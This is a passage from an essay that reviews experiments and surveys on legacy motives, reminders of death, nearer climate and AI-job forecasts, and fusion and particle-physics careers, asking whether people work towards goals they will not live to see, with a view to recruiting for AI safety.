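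Even if the messages worked, it is hard to say why, because the other groups read nothing. The messages also included direct arguments for action on climate change and warnings of disaster for the players' grandchildren, so an ordinary appeal of the same length might have done as well. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the time and money for a comparison text. They also chose not to ask whether the messages made players think more about their legacy, because asking might have given away the purpose of the experiment. Groups paid in the least after the reminder of death, an average of $32, compared with $34 after the message about powerlessness and $39.20 after the one about soldiers, but these differences are too small to rank the messages with confidence.

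Hurlstone and colleagues suggest another explanation. Most people in such games contribute if they expect the others to, so the messages may have worked by making players trust one another more, rather than by making them care much more about the future.

The experiment is also a poor test of the lifetime hypothesis. The trees would store carbon for 80 years, and the average player was 21, so most players could expect to be alive for much of the benefit. Players also knew exactly what they were buying, since each player's $45 would pay for 12 trees and the chief investigator had signed a letter promising to plant them. Hurlstone and colleagues expect legacy messages to work less well for a vaguer outcome, such as a donation to a group campaigning to keep fossil fuels in the ground. AI safety research is much more like that campaign than like planting trees.

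They also describe an older experiment that separates time from social distance. In 2008 the psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni gave staff at an American university $7 and asked how much they wanted to leave for another participant, who would receive that amount plus 50%. She told some of them that the other person would take part the same day, and others that it would be in six months. The recipient was either a fellow member of staff or a student at another university. People left less when the recipient came later, and also when the recipient was more socially distant. So delay seems to matter separately from who benefits. But the delay was only six months, and nearly all the participants could expect to live that long.

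### Writing about how one will be remembered

*How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) reports a pilot study in which 245 Americans answered questions about how much they wanted to leave a legacy, then said how much of a $10 bonus they would give to Trees for the Future, an environmental charity. The quarter with the weakest legacy motives gave $1.75 on average, and the quarter with the strongest gave $3.41. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. But this is only a correlation, and generous people may be more likely to say that they care about future generations.

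The main experiment addressed this by randomly assigning 312 other people either to write an essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for, which took about six and a half minutes, or to write nothing. The essay writers gave $3.34 of their $10, more than 40% above the $2.31 given by the other group. Because the experiment was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 cents to $1.70.

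The bonus was a lottery prize, so most participants would never receive it. If the researchers drew one winner, as they had in the pilot, each person had about a 1 in 312 chance of having to pay their pledge. The extra dollar that the average essay writer pledged therefore had an expected cost of about a third of a cent.

It is also unclear whether the legacy motive caused the increase. The essay raised people's scores on a legacy questionnaire from 4.19 to 4.47 on a six-point scale, but the evidence that this change explained the larger donations was weak. An essay about one's skills and good influence might make people feel generous whatever their interest in legacy. Because everyone gave to the same charity, the experiment could not show whether the essay made people less sensitive to delay.

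In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about legacy changes behaviour only when people feel some personal control over the outcome. This finding may matter more for AI safety, because a student who expects AGI in 2080 and has no idea how to affect it might write an essay about her legacy and still not work on AI safety.

*The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2025) reports four studies, with 3,656 participants, of how people divide wealth between their families and society. People who first reflected on how their lives would affect future generations allocated more to beneficiaries such as charities and less to their relatives. The researchers registered all four studies in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Goya-Tocchetto told the University at Buffalo (2023) that the effect on individual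 giving was small to medium.

This is better evidence than a single small experiment, although it all comes from one team. Unlike the tree experiments, it also shows that thoughts of the future turned people somewhat towards strangers, though one might expect such thoughts to turn them towards their own children, who are the most obvious part of most people's legacy. It does not measure how much people will give up themselves, because they were choosing who else should get the money.

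Zaval's essay question was about being remembered, and Hurlstone and colleagues call the desire to be remembered well perhaps one of the strongest human drives. *Altruism Versus Egoism Across the World* (Bae, 2026) suggests that most people want other things more. Bae used data on the legacy motives, life aspirations and personal values of over 900,000 people in more than 100 countries. People endorsed the wish to have an impact more strongly than egoistic legacy motives, and such differences were especially large among effective altruists and organ donors. People may flatter themselves when they answer such questions, but the finding is still encouraging for AI safety, where success may go unnoticed.

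### Reminders of death

If the legacy motive comes partly from knowing that we will die, a reminder of death should make people more generous towards the future. *It's Only a Matter of Time* (Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues, 2012) tested this in two experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes the first. Participants had a chance to win $1,000 in a lottery. Some read a newspaper article about an airline passenger who died in a freak accident, and others read a neutral story. All of them could then pledge part of any winnings to a charity for poor communities. Some were told that the charity would help people now, and others that it would help people in the future.

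This design is better than the climate game for studying delay, because both charities help needy strangers and differ only in when they help. The researchers expected people who had not been reminded of death to give less to the charity that would help later, as people usually do. Those who had read about the death instead gave more to that charity than to the one that would help now.

In the second experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company who had to divide a new energy source between present and future users. Those reminded of death again gave more to future users, particularly if they felt a connection with the recipients. The energy was imaginary, so participants gave up nothing of their own.

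If the result is right, it counts against the lifetime hypothesis, because under that hypothesis thinking about death should make people less interested in what happens after they die. But later attempts to find similar effects have had little success.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, asked 299 Americans to write about their own death, a visit to the dentist, or grocery shopping. They then asked whether the needs of the present generation or of future generations should come first. Of those who wrote about death, 63% chose future generations, compared with 52% for the dentist and 46% for shopping. The death group differed statistically significantly from the shopping group but not from the dentist group, so the effect may come from unpleasant thoughts in general.

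Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that thinking about death makes people more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. Their study was preregistered and had 189 usable participants, enough to detect an effect as large as the original. They found no significant effect, and the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. This undermines the general idea that a reminder of death makes people give more weight to the future. It does not directly contradict Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, because the participants were choosing between amounts of money for themselves, with a wait of months.

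The wider method, social priming, has a worse record. It uses subtle, incidental cues to change behaviour, as when people supposedly do better in a quiz after seeing the word "professor". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of such findings. Of the 18 replications whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was practically zero.

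This should worry us more when the cue was subtle. Several minutes of writing about one's legacy and three messages about duties to future generations are not subtle cues, so those experiments don't depend on whether social priming works. Their main weakness is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. A newspaper article about a freak accident, which participants thought they were reading for some other purpose, is much more like the cues whose effects have failed to replicate. So it seems reasonable to believe that asking people directly about their legacy has a small effect on what they give, and to put little weight on the experiments with reminders of death until an independent team repeats them with a large sample.

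### Lives now and lives in a century

A test of the lifetime hypothesis needs at least one benefit that comes after the participants are dead. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney included one in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), using surveys of about 3,000 American households. Respondents chose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving 6 lives in 25 years or 44 lives in 100 years.

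These are steep exchange rates, but they worsen more slowly between 25 and 100 years, when almost all of the respondents would die. The answers imply a discount rate of about 7.4% a year over the first 25 years and only about 2.7% over the following 75. If people mostly stopped caring about events after their own death, we would expect the higher rate in the later period. The decline resembles the flattening curve that psychologists find for ordinary rewards. With only two dates, we can't rule out a small drop in concern at death somewhere in between, but there is no sign of a large one.

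However, these answers may not measure how much people value future lives. Someone who prefers the present programme may expect medicine to improve over the next century, or doubt that a promise to save lives that far ahead will be kept. Shane Frederick showed in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) that the answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some wordings suggest that people care far less about future lives than present ones, and others that they care about both roughly equally, so 44 to 1 can't be treated as a fact about human nature. Survey respondents also give up nothing, whichever programme they choose.

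### From a few dollars to a career

Even in the climate game, a player who paid a fair share gave up only €20. Someone who left a job for one in AI safety that paid $30,000 a year less would give up $300,000 over ten years, along with whatever seniority they would have had in the old job.

Money that participants have just been handed is also unusually easy to give away. In *Chilling results*, Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure something closer to work. Nearly 3,000 people in Britain could spend up to ten minutes on a tedious task, naming the ink colour of printed words, and each correct answer earned 2.5p for an environmental charity. They first watched a video with a plain call to act on climate change. For some, the video also stressed how good it feels to help, how bad it feels not to, or what society expects. None of these additions produced more effort than the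 plain call alone. The appeal to good feelings seemed to reduce effort among people with strongly altruistic values, though results for subgroups are often unreliable. The study did not test an appeal to legacy, but its result is a reason to doubt that a message that raises donations will also get people to do dull work.

Motivation for a career also has to last for years, and Zaval and colleagues measured the effect of their essay within about ten minutes. Someone who changes jobs because of a stirring talk about future generations will have plenty of time to reconsider.

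In other ways, giving in the experiments is less rewarding than working on a cause. A player who pays for trees gets only satisfaction in return, whereas a researcher also gets a salary, colleagues and interesting problems. Even the person who takes the $30,000 pay cut may still be well paid. So a player who keeps all €40 might be happy to work on a problem that won't be solved for 60 years, if the job is good enough.

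The experimenters also report mainly what the average person or group does. In the Australian groups that played for trees without any messages, players paid something in about half their decisions and the maximum of $4 in about one in eight. Most of these groups still missed the target, because a group needs nearly everyone to contribute. AI safety is a small field, so it can recruit from the few who care most about the distant future.

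## Experiments that make a danger seem nearer

Recruiters can change when people expect AGI to arrive. If the lifetime hypothesis is right, a 30-year-old who comes to expect AGI in 2035 should become much more willing to act than one who comes to expect it in 2130.

The experiment closest to this question used nearer dates and asked about jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigning them to four groups. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The year in which "transformative AI" would do this was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group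 read no forecast.

Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody).

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group given no forecast, but no difference in policy views. With about 610 people in each group, they had a good chance of detecting a difference of a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) between two dates, which psychologists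 would call small. So the date probably had no large effect on worry, though it could have had a very small one.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. This is odd if people worry mainly about themselves, because anyone over 30 in 2024 will be over 66 in 2060, and most of the respondents will have retired. UC Merced's explanation is that a forecast for 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result may also be a fluke, since the groups given different dates did not differ reliably from one another.

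The experiment does not test the lifetime hypothesis, because most respondents could expect to be alive at all three dates. Someone who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 in 2060. To find out whether people are less concerned about a danger expected after their own death, Menon and Zhang would have needed another group that read about a date like 2130.

The forecasts also did little to change when people expected job losses to happen. This makes the null result harder to interpret, because a forecast can't motivate people by making job losses seem nearer if they still expect them at the same time. Perhaps the near dates didn't surprise people. In Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, which reports surveys of US adults, the median estimate in 2023 was that human-level AI was five years away. Someone who believed that would not have been surprised by a forecast of 2030, and would have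 thought 2060 was late. (The median for AI with "general intelligence" was only two years, so many respondents probably didn't have a very clear idea of what they were predicting.) Near dates would be even less surprising now. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) found that in May 2026 only 11% of Americans disagreed that this would happen within ten years.

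### Thirty attempts to bring climate change closer

Climate campaigners, like recruiters who lead with timelines, have long assumed that people fail to act because the danger seems distant. They therefore try to reduce the psychological distance of climate change, so that it seems closer in both time and place. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence for this assumption.

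Most people do not see climate change as distant. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reviews 27 opinion polls from around the world. In 12 of them, a consistent majority thought climate change had already begun, or would within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. The results depend a good deal on the question. In one poll, 76% of Americans said that climate change was affecting their everyday life, while in another only 21% of Britons said that it had already affected them significantly. The belief is not new, since 48% of Americans told Gallup in 1997 that climate change was already happening.

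The review also covers 30 experiments that tried to make climate change seem closer and measured outcomes such as support for climate policy, donations and willingness to drive less. According to the environmental news site Grist, more than 80% of them found no evidence that this worked.

Counting successes is a crude method. Small studies often miss real effects, but one or two experiments in 30 should appear to succeed by chance even if nearness does nothing, and journals prefer to publish successes. Five successes out of 30 are consistent with no effect or a small one, but a large effect would probably have produced more.

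Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, found similarly mixed results across 84 studies, 51 of which tested ways to change how distant climate change felt. Some of these attempts increased action or support for policy, some reduced it, and some made no difference. The messages did not even reliably make climate change feel closer. In interviews, some residents of a flood-prone area deliberately kept the threat distant to protect themselves from consequences they found overwhelming. Some people who say AGI is a century away may be doing the same, and if so, they are unlikely to welcome a nearer forecast.

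### Changing only the date

Many of these studies changed the danger's location as well as its timing, or compared vague descriptions such as "now" and "in the distant future". The most useful experiments for testing the lifetime hypothesis describe the same danger to everyone and vary only the year.

*Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 experiment with 320 students at the University of Western Australia. Most of the students watched a video map of rainfall dwindling over 70 years in their part of the state. The years shown ran from 1944 to 2014, from 1980 to 2050, or from 2015 to 2085, which put severe drought in the recent past, 35 years away or 70 years away. Each student then received an envelope with ten $1 coins and could put any number of them into a locked box for a charity that restores the local landscape.

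The students gave $6.03 on average, and the drought's date made no significant difference. Those who saw the drought arrive in 2014 tended to give less than those who saw it arrive in 2050 or 2085. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 2014 group may have thought of the drought as the status quo.

This experiment tests the lifetime hypothesis more directly than Menon and Zhang's. The average student was 21 and would be about 91 in 2085, so a large share of them could not expect to see the drought at its worst, yet those who read the 2085 version gave no less than the others. It is still a weak test, because only about 90 students saw each version and the researchers could easily have missed a difference of a dollar. All three groups also read that climate change was "happening now", and in the 2085 version rainfall declined throughout the students' lives. Students who read that version did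 not report feeling any further from climate change than the others did.

Students who felt closer to climate change gave somewhat more, whichever video they had watched. This doesn't show that feeling closer made them give more, because students who felt distant from climate change were also much more likely to doubt that it was real or serious. Wang and colleagues also point out that people who don't want to make sacrifices may come to see the problem as distant for that reason. Similarly, if a survey found that people with short AI timelines were keener on AI safety, that would not show that the timelines made them keen.

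Wang and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with dates. In one, researchers told Americans that major climate impacts would begin in 2020, 2047 or 2066, in either New York or Singapore. Conservatives supported climate policy most when they read about New York in 2066. Like Menon and Zhang's result for 2060, this suggests that people inclined to doubt a threat may find a later date easier to believe.

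The other experiment changed how near a date felt without changing the date. In 2010, Bashir and colleagues asked people to mark 2020 on a line that began in the present and ended in either 2025 or 2085. The mark falls two thirds of the way along the shorter line but near the beginning of the longer one. People who used the longer line felt closer to 2020, and those who felt closer reported more environmentally friendly behaviour. The effects were small, but if they are real, feeling that a date is near can matter even when people learn nothing new about when the event will happen. We would not expect this from either the lifetime hypothesis or the priority argument.

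### Different reasons for acting

Nearness might also change why people act without changing how many of them do, which would be consistent with construal level theory. Brügger, Morton and Dessai tested this in two experiments in *“Proximising” Climate Change Reconsidered* (2016). When judging the risks and deciding whether to support action, participants who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on how sceptical they were, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on how afraid they were.

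For AI, this would mean that someone who expects AGI in 2090 decides whether to work on AI safety mainly by judging whether the arguments are sound, while someone who expects it in 2030 is influenced more by fear. Persuading people to expect AGI sooner would then attract people who are frightened but might lose some who had found the arguments convincing, so the total number of recruits might hardly change.

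This pattern is uncertain because Brügger and colleagues found it when they asked people how afraid they were, but not when they tried to make people afraid. People who say they are afraid of climate change differ from others in many other ways, which might explain the result. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) offers some support from a separate experiment, in which frightening messages about the near future made people recognise the problem more than hopeful ones did.

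### Belief is easier to change than effort

The best evidence in favour of nearness comes from Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), who tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* reports that the message that aimed to make climate change feel closer most strengthened the belief that it is a threat. Support for climate policy rose most with a different message, which asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. That message drew attention to later generations rather than to how soon the danger would come.

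Both effects were small. The message about nearness strengthened belief by 2.3%, and the letter raised support for policy by 2.6%. Vlasceanu and colleagues also gave participants a tedious task that earned real trees. None of the 11 messages got people to do more of it, and several led them to do less. Lohmann and colleagues had no more success with their ink-colour task in Britain. So a message can persuade people that a threat is real, and even win support for a policy that others will carry out, without getting them to do a few more minutes of dull work, let alone change jobs.

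*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters from the future rather than to it, with 1,654 American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. One group read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after weak ones. A second group read about the same two futures in letters that an AI model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and received letters in the voice of that child.

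Parents who read letters from either the stranger or the child felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letters than after the report, and 0.05 points lower after the child's. Each parent could also keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a reforestation charity. The share who gave it away was three or four percentage points higher after the letters, which could easily be chance.

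This experiment tested whether parents are moved more by their child's future, a personal stake that can outlast their own life, than by the fate of a stranger, and it found no sign that they are. Everyone read about 2050, so it shows nothing about the effect of a date. The comparison with the factual report is less reliable, because the analysis left out people who had not read about both futures, and many more people skipped one or both of the letters than skipped part of the report. The parents who remained in the letter groups were therefore probably more patient or more interested than those in the report group. That should have made the letters look more effective than they were, so it can't easily explain their failure.

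One possible explanation is that parents who read the letters rated the good future 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely, on a seven-point scale, than parents who read the report. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. But it fits Steel and König's formula, in which a more vivid outcome does not help much if people also become less confident of reaching it. Ben Newell, a psychologist who did not work on van Valkengoed's review, drew a similar lesson from that review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). He thought campaigners might do better to convince people that they can act and that their actions will work.

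### Why extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something like sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random and asking which were the most and least persuasive.

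On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people struggle to pay attention to diffuse or long-term threats. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, from Neuroscience News, describes a separate study of more than 10,000 people. They too were more concerned about present problems such as bias and disinformation than about future catastrophes, although both worried them.

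This ranking is weak evidence for the lifetime hypothesis because timing does not explain it very well. Inequality and mental health are current problems, yet people also often picked messages about them as the least persuasive. Much of the poor score for mental health came from one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. Even without that message, the theme's average was only about zero, meaning people chose the remaining messages as most and least persuasive about equally often.

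Extinction differs from job loss in many ways besides its date. It has never happened, many people think it very unlikely, and it is unpleasant to think about. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute their result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience. Of these, only the poor grasp of exponential growth has much to do with timing, since people who underestimate how quickly AI will improve may find near dates unrealistic. They also acknowledge that these explanations come from research in other fields and that nobody had tested them directly on messages about AI risk. A fair test of timing would give people the same message about extinction with different dates.

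The differences between age groups are also inconclusive. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, who are the most likely to be alive for a late catastrophe. The lifetime hypothesis predicts this, though the difference is small and so is the group. But people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Few of them have many years of work left to lose, so they were probably thinking of their families.

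The ranking also doesn't measure how many people would act. Because the survey forced people to choose between messages, one theme had to come last even if every message would have persuaded them to contact their representative. The winning theme may not mobilise many people in practice. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

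### The few who might change careers

All these experiments measured averages in broad groups, so they could miss an effect on the few unusual people AI safety needs. Suppose a near date persuaded one American adult in 200 to look for work in AI safety and had no effect on anyone else. In one of Menon and Zhang's groups of 610, that would be about three people. Even if all three moved from the bottom of a seven-point scale to the top, the group's average would rise by only 0.03 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. Across the United States, though, one adult in 200 is more than a million people, many times more than the field could employ.

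People considering a career in AI safety also have plans that depend on when they expect AGI, unlike people answering a survey about basic income. A student who already believes that AI could be dangerous may start a doctorate if she expects AGI in 2050, but look for a job immediately if she expects it in 2030. She would be responding to whether her work will be finished in time, rather than whether she will live to see the outcome. If future experiments find that potential recruits are more sensitive to dates than the public is, this could therefore support the priority argument without supporting the lifetime hypothesis.

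Potential recruits may read about AI timelines for months and discuss them with friends who are changing their own plans, while Menon and Zhang's respondents read one short text. The social setting may matter. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a review of the research, describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues that tried making a future date feel close and telling people about social norms. Neither encouraged greener behaviour by itself, but people who received both reported more of it in the following weeks. If AI safety works similarly, a forecast could strongly affect people in a community that takes it seriously and have almost no effect on a stranger who reads it online.

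Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people already in AI safety are unusual because they can hear that they may all die and still work effectively. This is plausible, and would be a selection effect, because people who reacted to the same warnings by changing the subject never joined. If so, we can't reliably predict how most people would react to an alarming forecast from those who joined after reading one, or use a survey of the public to predict how people in the field would react.

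These are reasons to doubt that the null results apply to recruits, but they are not evidence that near dates help recruit people. An organisation that runs introductory courses on AI safety could test this by randomly sending each person on its mailing list one of two invitations, identical except that one described forecasts of AGI in the 2030s and the other described forecasts for the 2060s, and comparing how many people applied. If 1% of people normally applied, the organisation would have to send each version to nearly 8,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%.

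## Careers in fusion, space and climate work

Physicists began trying to generate power from nuclear fusion in the 1950s, and no company sells electricity from it yet. The people who joined them gave years of work, so their choices are better evidence about the lifetime hypothesis than experiments in which people give a few dollars. If people will only devote their careers to goals they expect to live to see achieved, fields with such distant goals should struggle to recruit, and recruiting should get easier whenever the expected date moves closer.

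### Fusion

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The largest attempt is ITER, an experimental reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The project goes back to a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. ITER's managers previously planned to switch the reactor on in 2025 and to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would need, in 2035. Under the schedule they presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and the reactor will start using that fuel in 2039, when a physicist who was 25 in 1985 will be 79. ITER will never supply electricity, which would have to come from later plants.

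Construction has gone better recently. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine modules, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

Fusion has had trouble finding people, but reports from within the field attribute this mostly to too little funding and teaching. *Workforce Development Through Research-Based, Plasma-Focused Activities* (2023) cites two assessments from the previous two decades that found a falling number of professors of plasma science (plasma is the hot, charged gas in which fusion happens), few departments that taught it and a slow supply of qualified people. In *Accelerating the Fusion Workforce*, Paz-Soldan, Belonohy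 and colleagues (2025) attribute drops in student engagement in the United States to decades of underfunding at universities. They see growing interest among students now, but laboratories and companies still struggle to fill posts.

Europe's public laboratories have a similar problem. EUROfusion's *2023 Human Resource Survey and Development Report* says that engineers and operators are hard to recruit and keep because the job market is competitive. Belonohy et al. (2025) add that few bachelor's courses cover fusion, although students choose a specialisation at that stage. In response, the UK plans to give presentations on fusion careers at 70% of the more than 100 British universities with relevant courses.

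These explanations come from employers and teachers, who have an interest in asking for more funding and could easily overlook a student who ruled out fusion at 18 because it always seemed to be 30 years away. But competition from other employers is a plausible reason for a shortage of engineers, and it has nothing to do with lifespans. A 35-year-old engineer can expect to live to see ITER's results whether she stays at a fusion laboratory or leaves for a better-paid job.

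Private companies have grown much faster. They directly employed just over 1,000 people in 2021 and 5,606 in 2026, according to industry figures reported by SolarQuarter (2026). The figures show no obvious jump after December 2022, when fusion in an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California for the first time released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. Those in The Engineer's *Private fusion attracting investment and boosting jobs* (2024) imply about 3,000 employees in 2023 and a little over 4,000 in 2024, and SolarQuarter gives 4,607 for 2025. The companies therefore added about 1,000 people a year from 2021 to 2024, about 500 in the next year and about 1,000 in the year after that.

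The 2021 and 2023 figures are too far apart to rule out a short burst of hiring right after the result. But investors were already putting large sums into fusion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, now one of the largest companies, raised $1.8 billion in December 2021, a year before the experiment succeeded. Some of the growth may also come from counting more firms, since the industry's annual survey covered 45 companies in 2024 and 56 in 2026.

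New employees of these companies get both a salary and the promise of an early result. About 70% of the firms expect the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). We cannot tell from the headcount whether people joined for the salary or the early result. For most of them, the lifetime hypothesis would predict little difference in motivation between a plant in 2035 and one in 2060, because someone who joined at 30 in 2021 will be 44 in 2035 and 69 in 2060, and can reasonably expect to see either.

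Fusion recruiters cite other attractions besides the date when fusion power is expected. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority's (UKAEA) *Case studies booklet* (2025) quotes an employee whose advice to future engineers is "don't join for the money!" The employee recommends the field for its cutting-edge technology, supportive colleagues and good work-life balance. In UKAEA's *Back to school*, an engineer describes a talk to pupils that mentioned the common goal of making fusion part of the world's energy supply. The reasons given for choosing such a career included curiosity, building things, travel, an exciting job and financial security. Because this is recruitment material, it shows what the employer expects to appeal to people rather than what persuaded them. Apart from the common goal, though, nearly all the attractions it mentions are available in the first year of the job.

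### Colliders that start after retirement

Particle physicists wait even longer, and several groups have asked young researchers how they feel about it. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, will stop operating in 2041. In May 2026 CERN (2026) announced its preferred successor, the FCC-ee, which would collide electrons with positrons and measure the Higgs boson very precisely. CERN's council aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it. heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) gives a target start date in the mid-to-late 2040s. The FCC-hh, a much more energetic proton collider, could use the same tunnel from about 2070.

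A physicist who was 28 in 2025 will be 51 in 2048 and 73 in 2070. She will probably live to see both machines start, but will probably have retired before the second one does. She is a useful case because she can expect to see the result without being able to work on it.

Amram and Cummings (2025), in *United States Early Career Researchers in Collider Physics input*, surveyed 105 young physicists, three quarters of them graduate students or postdocs. Respondents rated how excited they were by the physics of each proposed machine, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They also rated how much their enthusiasm would increase if the machine came sooner, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (greatly).

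| Proposed machine | Excitement about the physics | Increase if it came sooner |
|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Linear electron-positron collider | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| FCC-hh | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Muon collider | 4.1 or 4.6, depending on its energy | 4.5 |

Amram and Cummings conclude that excitement rises for every project if it comes sooner. This is not very surprising, because respondents could not answer that an earlier date would make a project less exciting, and hardly anyone would turn down an earlier machine at no extra cost. More interestingly, the projects are in the same order in both columns. The physicists were most impatient for the machines they found most exciting, so impatience may partly reflect how much somebody cares about a goal. The favourite was the muon collider, although some respondents worried that its technology was too uncertain for a realistic date.

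Of the 105 respondents, 24 also wrote comments, often about the dates. Several were sceptical of building the FCC-ee before the FCC-hh, because the machine most likely to make discoveries might not run during their careers. They warned that keeping the community together for so long might be difficult.

These comments come close to the lifetime hypothesis, but the limit in them is the end of a career. A retired physicist can enjoy reading about a discovery, but she cannot analyse the data. If taking part is what matters, a 60-year-old has an earlier cutoff than a 30-year-old, as the lifetime hypothesis predicts, but both cutoffs come well before death. In AI safety, a 50-year-old who expected AGI in 2050 might then lose interest even though she had a good chance of living to see it.

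The same respondents did not consistently choose the plan that would bring the proton collider sooner. When they ranked five plans from best to worst, going straight to a proton collider in about 2050 had an average rank of 3.1, and building the FCC-ee first and waiting until about 2070 for the proton collider averaged 3.2. The direct route would also mean a less energetic proton collider and no FCC-ee. If China built its own machine to study the Higgs boson, 64% preferred the direct route, compared with 43% if it did not. So these physicists seem to have cared about what the machines would add to knowledge as well as when they would start.

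Arling, Burgman and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger sample of 804 early-career researchers in Europe for *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update*. Respondents divided 90 points among nine priorities for the next collider, so an average priority would get 10. Starting as soon as possible got 7.65 points, the third-lowest score, and a quarter of respondents gave it none. Technological innovation got the most, with 15.17.

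Among the 99 respondents who already worked on future colliders, an early start ranked third, with 11.41 points. Arling and colleagues explain that these people want the excitement of running the machine they have spent years preparing. Yet they had joined the projects with the longest wait. Wanting a result soon evidently does not stop everybody from working towards a late one, though it may make them more likely to leave if the wait gets longer.

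Only about ten of the respondents worked on the FCC-hh, the machine furthest in the future, whereas about 110 named a proton collider as their preferred next machine. Young physicists may avoid a project that will not start until they are about to retire, or there may be few paid positions on it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The surveys show that young physicists worry about their jobs. In Arling and colleagues' survey, 89% intended to stay in particle physics, but only 45% thought their prospects of staying were okay or good. CERN's choice of strategy affected whether they would stay in academia, according to 31% of respondents and 44% of those in future collider studies. That choice would determine which machine CERN built, when it was built and where the jobs would be, so these percentages do not measure reluctance to wait.

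*U.S. Higgs Factory Consortium Input to the 2025 update* (2025) reports that young American physicists' first priority was a prompt decision about the next collider. A decision in 2028 would create jobs about 20 years before the first collisions. They wanted a more powerful machine as soon as possible after that, but they also mentioned career stability and research funding. Young European physicists had raised similar worries five years earlier. According to *Report on the ECFA Early-Career Researchers Debate* (2020), nearly all of them wanted another European collider after the LHC, but they had severe concerns that nobody had properly assessed the risk of delays.

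All these surveys have a selection effect. They only reached people who had already entered particle physics, so they missed talented students who chose another subject because of the 2048 start date. They also left out most older physicists, for whom the lifetime hypothesis makes its clearest prediction. A physicist who is 60 in 2026 will be 82 in 2048, when the FCC-ee might start, and 104 in 2070, when the FCC-hh might. Under a strong form of the hypothesis, she should have no interest in the FCC-hh. But physicists near the end of their careers do help to plan machines like these, and it would be useful to know how many would do so without the salary, status and company that come with the work.

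### From Apollo to Interstellar Probe

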